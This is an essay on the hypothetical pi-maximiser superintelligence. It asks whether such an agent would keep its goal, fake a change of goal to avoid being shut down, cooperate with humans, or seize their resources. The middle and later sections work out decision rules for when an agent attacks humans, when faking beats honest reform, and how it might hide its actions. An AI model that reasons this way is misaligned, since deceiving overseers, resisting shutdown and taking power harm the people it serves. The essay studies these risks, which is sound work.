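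The number of goals that intelligence would rule out also matters. Armstrong distinguishes "incompleteness", where humans could never build a superintelligence with certain goals, from "convergence", where every superintelligence they could build would end up with one of a few goals. Incompleteness would refute the orthogonality thesis as a general claim. But it wouldn't refute the first step of the pi argument unless finding digits of pi were one of the excluded goals, and it would give humans no reason to expect a superintelligence with one of the remaining goals to be kind.

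### Goals too vague to write down

Petersen has a more original reason for hope, which starts from the vagueness of most goals rather than from moral facts. If a machine is to maximise paperclips, somebody has to decide whether staples or clips 20 nanometres long count, and whether anything counts as a paperclip once there is no paper left and nobody to use it. Programmers can't settle all such questions in advance, so the machine will have to learn what its goal is.

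Learning a final goal is an odd idea. If the machine corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen proposes that the machine could look for the most coherent fit between its beliefs, the possible readings of its goal and the ways of achieving each. He thinks this search would gradually take in other people's goals. Software that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp boundary between itself and its successors, so it would treat their goals as continuous with its own. It would also find that it is a successor of the humans who designed it, who have ties to everybody else. Petersen argues that trying to reconcile all these goals is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

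A machine that thought about pi in this way might discover that its makers had only wanted to test a server, and stop after a few hundred trillion digits. But it is doubtful that learning about other people's goals would lead the machine to adopt them. People can know exactly what their parents hoped for and want something else. Petersen is cautious because his argument relies on many plausible claims all being true. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be highly ethical at about 30%.

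He also admits that the argument doesn't cover simple goals that a machine doesn't need to learn. If somebody could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and size, and that were enough to start a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". Pi looks like a clear example of such a goal, since a one-line formula determines every digit.

The formula doesn't fully specify the goal, however. The pi-maximiser wants some memory to hold the digits, and "memory" and "hold" are about as vague as "paperclip". For example, it isn't obvious whether an encrypted digit counts if nobody has the key. Petersen also tentatively suggests that no superintelligence could have a truly simple goal, because the enormous range of means it has to consider may make the goal itself complicated. A designer could remove much of the vagueness by specifying one type of memory chip and the voltages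 that stand for each digit. That goal would be even stranger than wanting digits of pi, but a machine could pursue it without having to work out what anyone had meant.

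## Would the agent keep the goal once it could change it?

A machine that can redesign its own processors could presumably also rewrite whatever makes it want digits of pi. The second step of the argument is that the pi-maximiser would have reason to prevent that change. People who expect a superintelligence to outgrow pi think it would eventually make the change, or at least let it happen.

Suppose the machine is considering whether to become a lover of art. If it keeps its goal, it expects to compute 100 units of digits over its lifetime. If it switches, it will finish the calculation it has already started, which adds 2 units, and then fill its memory with paintings that give it 1,000 units of artistic satisfaction. The art lover would be very happy with this outcome, but the machine making the decision is still a pi-maximiser, so it compares only

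E(digits | keep pi) = 100

E(digits | switch to art) = 2

and keeps its goal. Raising the artistic satisfaction to a million units would make no difference, because satisfaction isn't a digit of pi. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe the same test for a machine that makes paperclips and is thinking of switching to thumbtacks.

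*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an idealised agent that can rewrite itself never chooses to change its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. The proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement, which matters when there is a tie. A pi-maximiser would be indifferent to acquiring a love of art that affected its choices only when two plans were expected to produce exactly the same number of digits, as long as acquiring it didn't lead to fewer digits.

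The result also depends on the agent judging the future by its present goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with a "hedonistic" agent, which judges each future moment by the goal it will have then. A hedonistic agent would count the 1,000 units of artistic satisfaction. It would do even better by giving itself a goal that anything would satisfy, and it does modify itself if it can.

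None of this applies to instrumental goals, which the pi-maximiser would change all the time. It might want a factory on Monday and want to demolish it on Tuesday after finding a better design. It needn't care much about its own survival either. Bostrom argues that for software, which can copy itself and move between machines, keeping the same final goal is in a sense more basic than survival. A pi-maximiser would accept its own deletion if a faster program with the same goal took its place.

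Keeping the goal is only a means to more digits, though, so the agent would sometimes put it at risk. Suppose an upgrade makes the agent 1% more productive but has a 0.1% chance of corrupting its goal, after which it computes nothing. The upgrade multiplies expected digits by 1.01 × 0.999, or about 1.009, so the agent accepts it. After a thousand such upgrades, its expected output is about 7,700 times what it was, but the chance that it still wants digits of pi is only 37%. The agent would look for safer upgrades first and check its copies for errors, but it wouldn't need to be sure of keeping its goal. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that such a goal would survive in practice.

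### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. Two of them hardly affect a pi-maximiser.

An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate. People often have such wishes. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have a child partly because they want to become a person who loves their child for its own sake, and they know that having one will change them in this way. A pi-maximiser has no such wish, because its only final goal is about digits. Designers could add one, but the agent would then no longer want only digits of pi.

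Storing a goal also takes up memory, and an agent may delete a part that is unlikely ever to matter. Miller and colleagues mention a machine with one goal if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the machine has proved or disproved the conjecture, it can safely delete the half that no longer applies. The goal of maximising digits of pi has no obvious part to delete. Even if its description took up a megabyte, deleting it would make room for only about 2.4 million digits, and the machine would then have no reason to compute any more digits.

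Other agents' preferences about the pi-maximiser's goals are more of a problem, because it could gain by changing its goals to satisfy them. If the owner of a continent's power stations offered it all their electricity on condition that it came to care a little about opera, it might accept. It could even gain by changing its goals to frustrate other agents' preferences. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies and openly makes itself hate green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which produces more of the paperclips it originally wanted. A pi-maximiser could similarly make itself hate digits of pi on green disks.

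The exception most likely to matter is what Bostrom calls social signalling. An agent may miss out on good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its side. It could then make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. A pi-maximiser that still depended on humans for its hardware and electricity would be in this position.

In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom gives another reason an agent might change its goal. It applies to agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Such an agent might adopt a goal that includes being kind to those other agents, because doing so would be evidence that they had done the same for it. But Bostrom points out that the agent could get the same result without changing its goal, by always acting as if it had that goal.

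### A pi-maximiser that learns to care

Miller and colleagues focus on the problem of trust. They begin with a story about a paperclip-maximising artificial general intelligence (AGI) that reaches human level and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would probably know that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires, because it expects this to lead to more paperclips. Later it adds the flourishing of humanity. Because of these changes, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

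The same could happen with pi. Suppose that humans will switch off an unreformed pi-maximiser with a probability of 90%, and that it will compute 1,000 units of digits if they don't. If it really comes to care about them, the probability falls to 5%, but it will spend much of its time on human welfare and compute only 400 units. Then

E(digits | keep pi alone) = 0.10 × 1,000 = 100

E(digits | care about humans too) = 0.95 × 400 = 380

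and the machine makes the change for the sake of pi. Afterwards it has a second terminal goal, which it has reason to protect in turn. This would be much better for humans than cooperation from an unreformed pi-maximiser, because the machine would go on caring about them after it had stopped needing them.

The construction works only if the machine expects to do better by its old goal, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the machine would do even better by faking the change. If the pi-maximiser can fool everyone, it gets the full 1,000 units. Even if humans would switch it off before it computed anything once they detected the fake, faking is better than really making the change whenever the chance of success exceeds 38%.

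Humans would therefore need evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues suggest that a machine could show others its code, rewrite the code to make its goals easier to read, or submit to a program that reports its utility function and nothing else. Even a sincere change might not last, because the old pi-maximiser could hide a virus that later restored its original goal. The reformed machine would have to search itself for the virus, and in the story the AGI briefly considers destroying itself in case it has missed something.

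Agents that deal with one another repeatedly have reason to protect their reputations by keeping their word, which could make such drastic changes unnecessary. That reason is weaker for an agent that can rewrite itself, because after breaking a promise it could publicly give itself a strong aversion to breaking promises and win back its partners. Its partners can foresee this, so they have less reason to trust its reputation to begin with.

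Changing a goal once can also make it easier to lose. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that become allies and agree to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its tastes. They agree, because under their shared goal the extra thumbtacks from working together make up for the loss of every paperclip. The original paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, although it chose both changes voluntarily. To avoid this, a pi-maximiser that agreed to care about humans would want to add a rule against any later change that was bad for computing pi. The humans might reasonably distrust it because of that rule.

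How much the machine would change its goal depends on the other agents around it. Miller and colleagues expect some changes if a few other agents are powerful enough to matter. They also consider a harsher case, in which many AGIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, don't coordinate to limit the competition, and die if they fall even slightly behind. Each then gives up nearly all of its original goal in favour of whatever best influences the others. The survivors end up with almost the same utility function, which is very good for survival but needn't include any concern for humans.

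If one AGI is by far the most powerful agent, however, it doesn't need anyone's trust, so it keeps its goal. Bostrom's warning is most serious in this case. Humans could benefit from the pi-maximiser's need for trust only if it had that need while they were still strong enough to make demands and could tell whether it had met them. A pi-maximiser that became overwhelmingly powerful within days might never have to bargain with them.

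### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) make the more basic objection that an agent makes no mistake, by the standards Bostrom uses, when it abandons its goal. Those standards cover only means-rationality, the paper's term for choosing suitable means to one's ends, and not whether the ends are worth having.

Suppose the pi-maximiser computes digits all Monday, drops its goal at midnight and spends Tuesday on paintings. It computes no digits on Tuesday, but by then it no longer wants any. On each day it does what its goal that day requires, so it seems never to have been irrational.

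This resembles a familiar view about means and ends. Someone who wants to run a marathon but won't train can become consistent by training or by giving up the marathon, and on this view they aren't rationally required to do one rather than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* reports the objection that they could also stop believing that the marathon requires training. This seems less rational than the other two options, so perhaps the ways of becoming consistent are not all equally good.

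The best reply to the timing problem is that the agent makes its mistake when it decides not to preserve its goal. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a critic describes Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unfinished. When she decided not to press the button, she still wanted the wall to be blue and knew that pressing it was necessary.

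Southan and colleagues anticipate this as the "delay objection". They agree that it would normally be irrational for Marian to deprive herself on the first day of the means to finish on the second, for example by throwing away her only brush. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because by the time the wall goes unpainted, she no longer has the goal of painting it. The critic answers that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means, not about whether one eventually fails. This seems right, because throwing away the brush and giving up the goal would both leave the wall unpainted, and Marian can foresee this in either case while she still wants the wall blue.

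Another commenter suggested that the paper describes only an extremely short-sighted agent. If a machine counts only the digits it will compute in the next second, it has no reason to prefer an action that yields ten digits over one that yields ten digits and also makes it want cakes. Southan replied that the argument doesn't depend on short-sightedness. In any case, a pi-maximiser that looked only one second ahead would be no threat, because it would never start a long project such as building a power station.

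Southan and colleagues don't predict that superintelligences will drop their goals. In the discussion, Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and finds it plausible that AI systems will judge the whole future by their present standards. But that is an extra assumption, and it can't be taken for granted in a thesis meant to cover every likely superintelligence. The pi-maximiser satisfies it by definition. It wants as many digits as possible to exist, whether or not it still wants them later, and it ranks all its actions, including changing its goal, by expected digits. It would therefore keep its goal in the art example even if Southan and colleagues were right that dropping a goal is never irrational.

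### Wouldn't it get bored?

People often give up projects without discovering any flaw in them, because they get bored or the work starts to seem pointless. Computing digits of pi for a billion years sounds like an extreme example of a project people would give up for these reasons.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answer this question in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The page *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?* describes a machine whose only objective is to make as many tiny titanium cubes as it can. It works out which actions lead to the most cubes and performs them. It can understand itself completely and rewrite itself freely, but it makes only changes that lead to more cubes. It may know exactly what happiness is like for humans and how to redesign itself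 to feel it, but it wouldn't do so, because pursuing happiness wouldn't produce more cubes.

Another page, *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, adds that an AI wouldn't feel boredom by default, and that if it did, it wouldn't necessarily find the same things boring as people do. On this account, humans care about fun because of their biology and ancestry, so a machine won't care about it just because it is intelligent.

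Boredom helps stop people from repeating things that don't work. A pi-maximiser would need some other way to notice a lack of progress and try something else, because it would lose digits if it spent a century on a hopeless method for faster multiplication. Since it would judge progress by expected digits, this substitute for boredom could make it give up on an algorithm, a chip design or a planet, but would give it no reason to give up on pi.

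The machine would tire of pi only if its designers or its training had given it some further trait, such as a tendency to lose interest in any repetitive activity. If this were a quirk in how it worked, the machine would foresee that the quirk would eventually make it abandon pi, perhaps for chess in ten thousand years. It would compute more digits without the quirk, so it would remove it while it still wanted to. If the machine instead valued variety for its own sake, it would have no reason to remove that preference just to get more digits, but then it would never have wanted only digits of pi.

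A sense of pointlessness would similarly require the machine to care about whether its work had a point, in addition to caring about digits, unless moral insight could motivate it by itself. Humans do care about this, and Bostrom suggests that we often let our values drift because we don't know exactly what they are. Someone who gives up stamp collecting after thirty years may be finding out that they had wanted company or a sense of order all along, but the pi-maximiser has no such hidden wish to discover.

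## How long would humans be useful to it?

A pi-maximiser would cooperate with humans for as long as it expected to get at least as many digits with them around as without them. The third step of the argument, that people matter to it only through their effect on expected digits, follows from the definition of the agent, but the fourth step, that keeping them around would at some point mean fewer digits overall, does not.

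Let D be the number of digits the agent would compute if every human vanished at no cost to it. Four other quantities matter, all in expected digits:

- Labour (L): the extra digits it gets from human work.
- Upkeep (U): the digits it forgoes because people use land, energy and materials.
- Risk (R): the digits it expects to lose because people might stop it.
- Action (A): the digits it would expect to lose by acting against people, including the chance that the attempt fails and they switch it off.

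Cooperating yields D + L − U − R, and acting against humans yields D − A. The agent therefore cooperates while

L + A ≥ U + R

Some invented numbers show how the balance could change as the agent matures:

| | Young agent | Mature agent |
|---|---|---|
| Digits if humans vanished (D) | 5 | 10,000 |
| Labour (L) | 1,000 | 100 |
| Upkeep (U) | 20 | 400 |
| Risk (R) | 100 | 50 |
| Action (A) | 4 | 300 |
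| Total if it cooperates | 885 | 9,650 |
| Total if it acts against humans | 1 | 9,700 |

The young agent would be foolish to attack, because without people it would soon lose power. The mature agent attacks even though human labour still brings it 100 units, so people can be in danger long before their work becomes worthless. The agent may also tolerate people who take more from it than they add. If it would lose 400 units by attacking instead of 300, the mature agent would keep cooperating, because it would lose only 350 that way.

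It could also postpone the decision. If it expected to lose 300 units of resources by acting now but only 10 by acting in a year, and 30 by coexisting with humans until then, it would wait.

Good conduct in the early stage is therefore no evidence that the machine cares about humans for their own sake. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a new machine cares about humans and a 50% chance that it only wants digits. During a power cut, the machine gives up its electricity to a hospital. A caring machine would do that, but so would a young pi-maximiser that expected its owners to shut it down otherwise. The chance that the machine cares is still 50%, and would be even after a thousand such favours, although the favours do show that it understands its situation.

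### What a young pi-maximiser needs people for

A machine that has just become superintelligent still runs on hardware that people built and look after. It would need them for at least four things:

- Chips: people mine the quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and run the factories that etch circuits into them.
- Power: people build power stations, keep them running and mend the lines.
- Repair: somebody has to replace failed drives and leaking pumps.
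- Legal standing: the machine can't own its servers or sign an electricity contract.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein discuss the last of these in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). Under current law, they explain, an AI system is the property of whoever creates it. Its owner may copy, modify or delete it, and owns anything it earns. A pi-maximiser that made a fortune designing drugs would have to persuade a person or a company to spend the money on storage.

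Workers' knowledge of how to run chip factories could be harder to replace than their physical labour. In a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a very capable system could work out the rest by trial and error. Her second point matters more for a superintelligent pi-maximiser, because it would be far better than any human at learning.

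Cotra guesses that it currently takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems. Even 50 million would be only about 0.6% of humanity. These workers need farmers, doctors and teachers, and they would probably stop work if the machine harmed their families, so it couldn't discard everyone else. But the decision rule also applies to groups within humanity, and the machine might not need all of them.

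### When could AI systems manage without humans?

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence) describes a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would need robots to maintain its power supply and the buildings that house its chips. To keep growing, it would also have to mine raw materials, make new chips and find substitutes for whatever ran out. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves.

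In January 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Her forecast depends on deployment as well as ability, because AIs that could run power stations would still need people if people were running all the stations. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the technology was good enough.

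In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Lee disagree sharply about how long AI would depend on humans. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance that AI becomes self-sufficient within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never does at 10% or 20%.

Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their software is poor, so better AI would quickly make them useful. Lee thinks their bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just the right force, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Lee argues that a robot isn't worth buying if its elbow motor wears out after a week. He also points to a company whose delivery robots seemed to work well on a university campus six years ago but still haven't spread everywhere.

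Cotra's ten years seems tight for humanoid robots alone. If factories made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years, even if none wore out. Reaching 100 million, the low end of Lee's estimate, would take more than 13 years. Self-sufficiency within ten years would require faster growth, a need for fewer robots, or some other technology. Cotra allows for another technology, such as tiny, partly biological, self-copying machines that a superintelligence might invent. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find something, but thinks it might take decades to develop.

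Both forecasts are about AI development in general, but a pi-maximiser would by definition be superintelligent from the start. It would look for the fastest route and have strong reasons to hide its actions. It could also get people to build the factories and robots that would replace them, perhaps by selling the robots as a way to end dangerous work. People might then be most useful to it in the years just before it stopped needing them.

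An AI that needed humans might still deny them freedom. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before AI became fully self-sufficient, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra thinks the number of people required could fall to thousands, while Lee expects it to remain far higher, because somebody has to be at the mine in Chile when a machine there breaks down. If Cotra is right, the AI might need to coerce or persuade only as many people as live in a small town.

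### Would it pay to trade?

Grace (2023) argues that ants could do useful work for us, in reply to people who expect a superintelligence to have no use for humans and often say that we don't trade with ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase away other insects and look for leaks inside walls. She estimates that a colony of a million would work for about $5 of sugar a day and could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria floor, a job that would probably cost more with human cleaners. We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, but an AI could tell us.

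A creature with no skills can still be useful if it understands a warning. Ants that left the kitchen when asked would save people the trouble of killing them. But Grace concedes that we may eventually be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us, because ants can do things that people can't, while AI systems may learn to do everything that people do.

Humans could still be useful to a machine that was better than them at everything. Suppose that in one day the pi-maximiser can compute 1,000 units of digits or do 100 repairs, while a human can compute one unit or do one repair. The machine computes 10 fewer units for each repair it does, while a human computes only one fewer. The human therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in repairs, despite being a hundred times slower at them.

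Suppose one repair is needed each day. If the machine does it, it computes 990 units that day. If it hires the human and pays 4 units' worth of food and electricity, it ends with 996. The human also gains, because the same work would otherwise have produced only one unit. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade in this way, even if one of them makes everything with less labour.

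But suppose the land and energy that support the human could yield 50 units of digits a day, and the machine could take them without using any resources or taking any risk. If it took them and did its own repairs, it could compute 1,040 units a day. It would compute more digits by trading with the human than by leaving the human alone, but it would compute the most by taking the land and energy. At the same wage, the human would have to do six repairs a day to be worth keeping.

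Ricardo's result doesn't rule this out. It shows that trading is better than not trading, but it assumes that each side keeps what it owns, so it doesn't show whether trading is better than theft. In his example, England sells cloth to Portugal and buys wine. Each country can either trade or make both goods at home, and England doesn't have the option of seizing Portugal's vineyards.

Salib and Goldstein consider an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible, a goal similar to the pi-maximiser's. If a shortage of chips limits its work, it would rather hire people to look after its servers than use scarce computing power to control robots, because employing people takes few chips. If energy is the limit, however, it would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

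They add that a more capable AI might gain more from trade, because its time or computing power would be worth more. In the repair example, chips that were ten times faster would raise the value of a human repair from 10 units to 100. This is true, but the same chips would presumably raise the yield of the human's land and energy from 50 units to 500, so the machine would still gain five times as much by taking the land and energy as it saves from one repair. If the machine instead became ten times better at repairs, it would use only one unit per repair, the same as the human, and there would be nothing to gain from trade.

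A pi-maximiser might well be limited mainly by chips at first. As it later learned to turn more kinds of matter into storage, the scarce resources would increasingly be the ones people need to live.

### Wages too low to live on

Nobody has to steal anything for this to become a problem. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), by Matthew Barnett, argues that comparative advantage guarantees people something to do but doesn't guarantee that it will pay enough to buy food. Barnett starts from a standard model in which output depends on technology A (not the A in the decision rule), labour L, capital K and land W:

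Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, with a + b + c = 1

In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If AI can do any job, building more AI has the same effect as adding workers. If labour and capital both double while technology and land stay the same, the wage is multiplied by 2^(−c), where c is land's share of output. If c is 0.1, each doubling lowers the wage by about 7%, and ten doublings cut it in half.

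Better technology could more than make up for this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett expects it may do so for many years. But technology can't improve forever. Growth of only 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

In an economy without AI, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people starve and the remaining workers, now scarcer, are paid more. AI removes this floor, because machines that need less energy than a person to do the same job can keep working at wages too low for a human to live on. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

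*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In the model, some inessential jobs may remain exclusively human, but wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources needed to replace human work. In the repair example, that would be 10 units, and the machine would never pay more, however badly the human needed the money.

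Low wages needn't mean poverty for people who own assets. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation would probably make most people much better off, because they also receive income from sources other than wages, such as investments. In an earlier article, Barnett also mentions welfare payments and charity, but warns that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Property is weak protection against a pi-maximiser, which would respect a landowner's title only while doing so got it more digits.

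### Could legal rights make trade last?

Salib and Goldstein hope that the law can make trade more attractive than conflict. They begin with a game in which humans and AIs each decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, both get 3,000 points. If both attack, they get 1,000 each. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side gets more points by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack, even though both would have preferred peace.

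"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. In its model, each successful trade is worth 3 points to each side, so 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 points available from a surprise attack. Even then, a side that expects to be attacked should still attack, but legal rights could help each side believe that the other means to keep trading.

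The result depends on trade continuing for a very long time. If there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that it will be the last, the expected total from trading is only 3,000 points, and attacking yields more. Salib and Goldstein also treat the gain from attacking as fixed, but land that a pi-maximiser seized would keep producing digits. In the repair example, taking the land brings in 44 more units a day than trading. If the attack used up 100,000 units, the AI would recover them in a little over six years. A longer future would then make attacking more attractive, the opposite of the result in their model.

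Humans have a better chance of peace because war is destructive. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side can expect to end up with 40%, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them a little more. People could strengthen their position by preparing to destroy things the AI wanted if it attacked. But if the AI had a 95% chance of winning the same war, it would expect 76% of all resources and demand at least that much. If it were certain to win without any damage, it would have no reason to accept less than everything.

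Salib and Goldstein accept that rights wouldn't restrain an AI this powerful. They are mainly concerned with moderately powerful systems, which could threaten humanity but might lose a war and could still gain from human labour. Without rights, they argue, such a system would expect its owners to shut it down or reprogram it, so it would have little to lose by attacking. Rights would give it something to lose, though at worst they might only delay the conflict.

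A delay would help people if they used it to improve their defences, but the pi-maximiser could use the same years to build robots and better chips. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves, and would let courts stop enforcing an AI's contracts if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. A pi-maximiser would find it difficult to accept these conditions honestly. It would want the money for more copies, better algorithms and more hardware, and each of these would also make it less dependent on the people it was trading with.

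## Would it leave humans alone once they were no longer useful?

A pi-maximiser would probably not leave humans alone once they were no longer useful. It would have no grudge against them, but it could use almost everything that keeps them alive, and for a time they might still be able to stop it.

A machine that wanted only digits of pi would still want land and sunlight, because it would need hardware and power to compute them. In *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*, another page of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with mining. Humans evolved on the Earth's surface and have few instincts about what lies a hundred metres below it, yet they dig huge mines because they want things made of metal. The machine would dig for much the same reason, to get materials for its hardware.

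MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) lists three ways in which a superintelligence with no interest in humans could wipe them out:

- Resources: people need air, water, food and sunlight, and the machine could use all of these, as well as their bodies, for something else.
- Threat: people might interfere with the machine or build a rival to it.
- By-products: its factories and power stations might make the planet uninhabitable without anyone intending it.

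A fact can weaken one of these reasons without weakening the others. For example, plentiful energy in space gives a superintelligence less reason to take Earth's resources, but it doesn't stop humans from building a rival.

### A universe divided into regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the argument about resources into a small mathematical model. The model's universe consists of *n* regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends on that action and its current state. Nothing that happens in one region directly affects another.

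The regions are connected only through the agent's stock of resources. Before each step, the agent divides this stock among the regions, and what it can do in each region depends on the resources it has assigned there. An action may use up resources, leave them intact or yield new ones. Resources include energy, matter and technology, such as a machine that turns sand into chips.

The agent scores the final state of the universe by adding up a score for each region,

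U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

and chooses the feasible series of actions with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there. Suppose humans live in a region *h* to which the agent is indifferent. It would then act in *h* only to get resources for use elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it preserves whatever resources it borrows and yields something new at some point. Solar panels are their example, because they take energy to make but eventually pay it back. Call a plan for region *h* the harvest and a plan for all the other regions the project, and let *u* be the best score the agent can get in the other regions while taking nothing from *h*. The main theorem has three conditions:

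1. The harvest is a cheap lunch, and it borrows only what the project leaves idle.
2. The harvest yields everything the project needs from outside, in time for the project to use it.
3. The project scores more than *u*.

If some harvest and some project meet these conditions, every optimal strategy includes at least one action that yields new resources from *h*. Since the agent is indifferent to *h*, that region adds the same constant *c* to every total. A strategy that takes nothing from *h* therefore scores at most *u* + *c*. The harvest and the project together score more than that, so a strategy that takes nothing from *h* can't be optimal.

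Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious, but it shows a sceptic which condition to dispute. A pi-maximiser easily meets the third condition, because extra matter and energy let it compute more digits and it never has enough. The first two depend on engineering, since the machine has to get more out of the human region than it puts in, without taking resources from a better project elsewhere.

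The theorem is also weaker than it looks, because even a machine that took only one bucket of sand from the Sahara would satisfy it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a stronger result in an example they call the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of cells and each cell contains 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible outside the human region, and it doesn't care what the cells inside that region contain.

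A 1 stands for a memory cell with the correct digit of pi, and a 0 for a cell with the wrong one. In a simple example, the human region has four cells and the other regions contain four 0s in total. If the agent leaves the human region alone, it can burn two of the 0s to correct the other two. If it burns all four human cells, it can correct all four 0s. In general, if the other regions start with at least as many 0s as the human region has cells, every optimal strategy burns all the human cells or all but one.

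A real pi-maximiser would have some use for the human region, because it could store digits there too, but that doesn't help the people who live in it. When the agent in the Bit Universe also wants 1s in the human region, it sets as many cells as it can to 1 and burns the rest, leaving at most one 0. It has no reason to keep any of the cells the way people had arranged them.

The model also simplifies by assuming that the agent knows exactly what each action will do and that it exists outside the universe, where nobody can unplug it. Humans appear only as part of how their region responds to the agent's actions.

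### How much is there to take?

Yudkowsky's best-known remark on this subject is that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares (2023) explains in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people haven't taken cows apart for spare parts partly because they don't yet know how to turn the parts into something more useful than a cow. A superintelligence might know how to turn a person's parts into something more useful to it than the person.

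The atoms in human bodies would add very little, though. Eight billion people averaging 60 kilograms have a combined mass of about 5 × 10^11 kilograms, or about 10^-13 of the Earth's 6 × 10^24 kilograms. At the storage density that Sandberg and colleagues considered practical, one adult's atoms could hold nearly 2 × 10^27 digits of pi, trillions of times the current record. But a machine that had already turned the rest of the Earth into memory could store only about one part in ten trillion more digits by adding everyone's bodies.

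Living things also contain energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that plants and other biomass hold roughly 10^8 joules of chemical energy per square metre, about ten times what that area receives from the Sun in a day. Even if every square metre of the globe held that much, oceans included, the total would be 5 × 10^22 joules. That would cover humanity's present energy use for about 80 years, so it could be very useful to a machine still short of power, but the Sun gives off the same amount in about a tenth of a millisecond.

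Sunlight is the more serious loss. A machine that wanted all the Sun's energy could surround it with collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. The Earth has a radius *R* of about 6.4 million metres and orbits at a distance *d* of about 150 billion metres, so the share of the Sun's light that reaches it is

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

or about one part in 2.2 billion. If energy limits how many digits the machine can compute, leaving a gap in the collectors for the Earth costs it roughly that share of its digits. This number comes from geometry and is hardly in doubt. What may be wrong is the assumption that energy is the limit.

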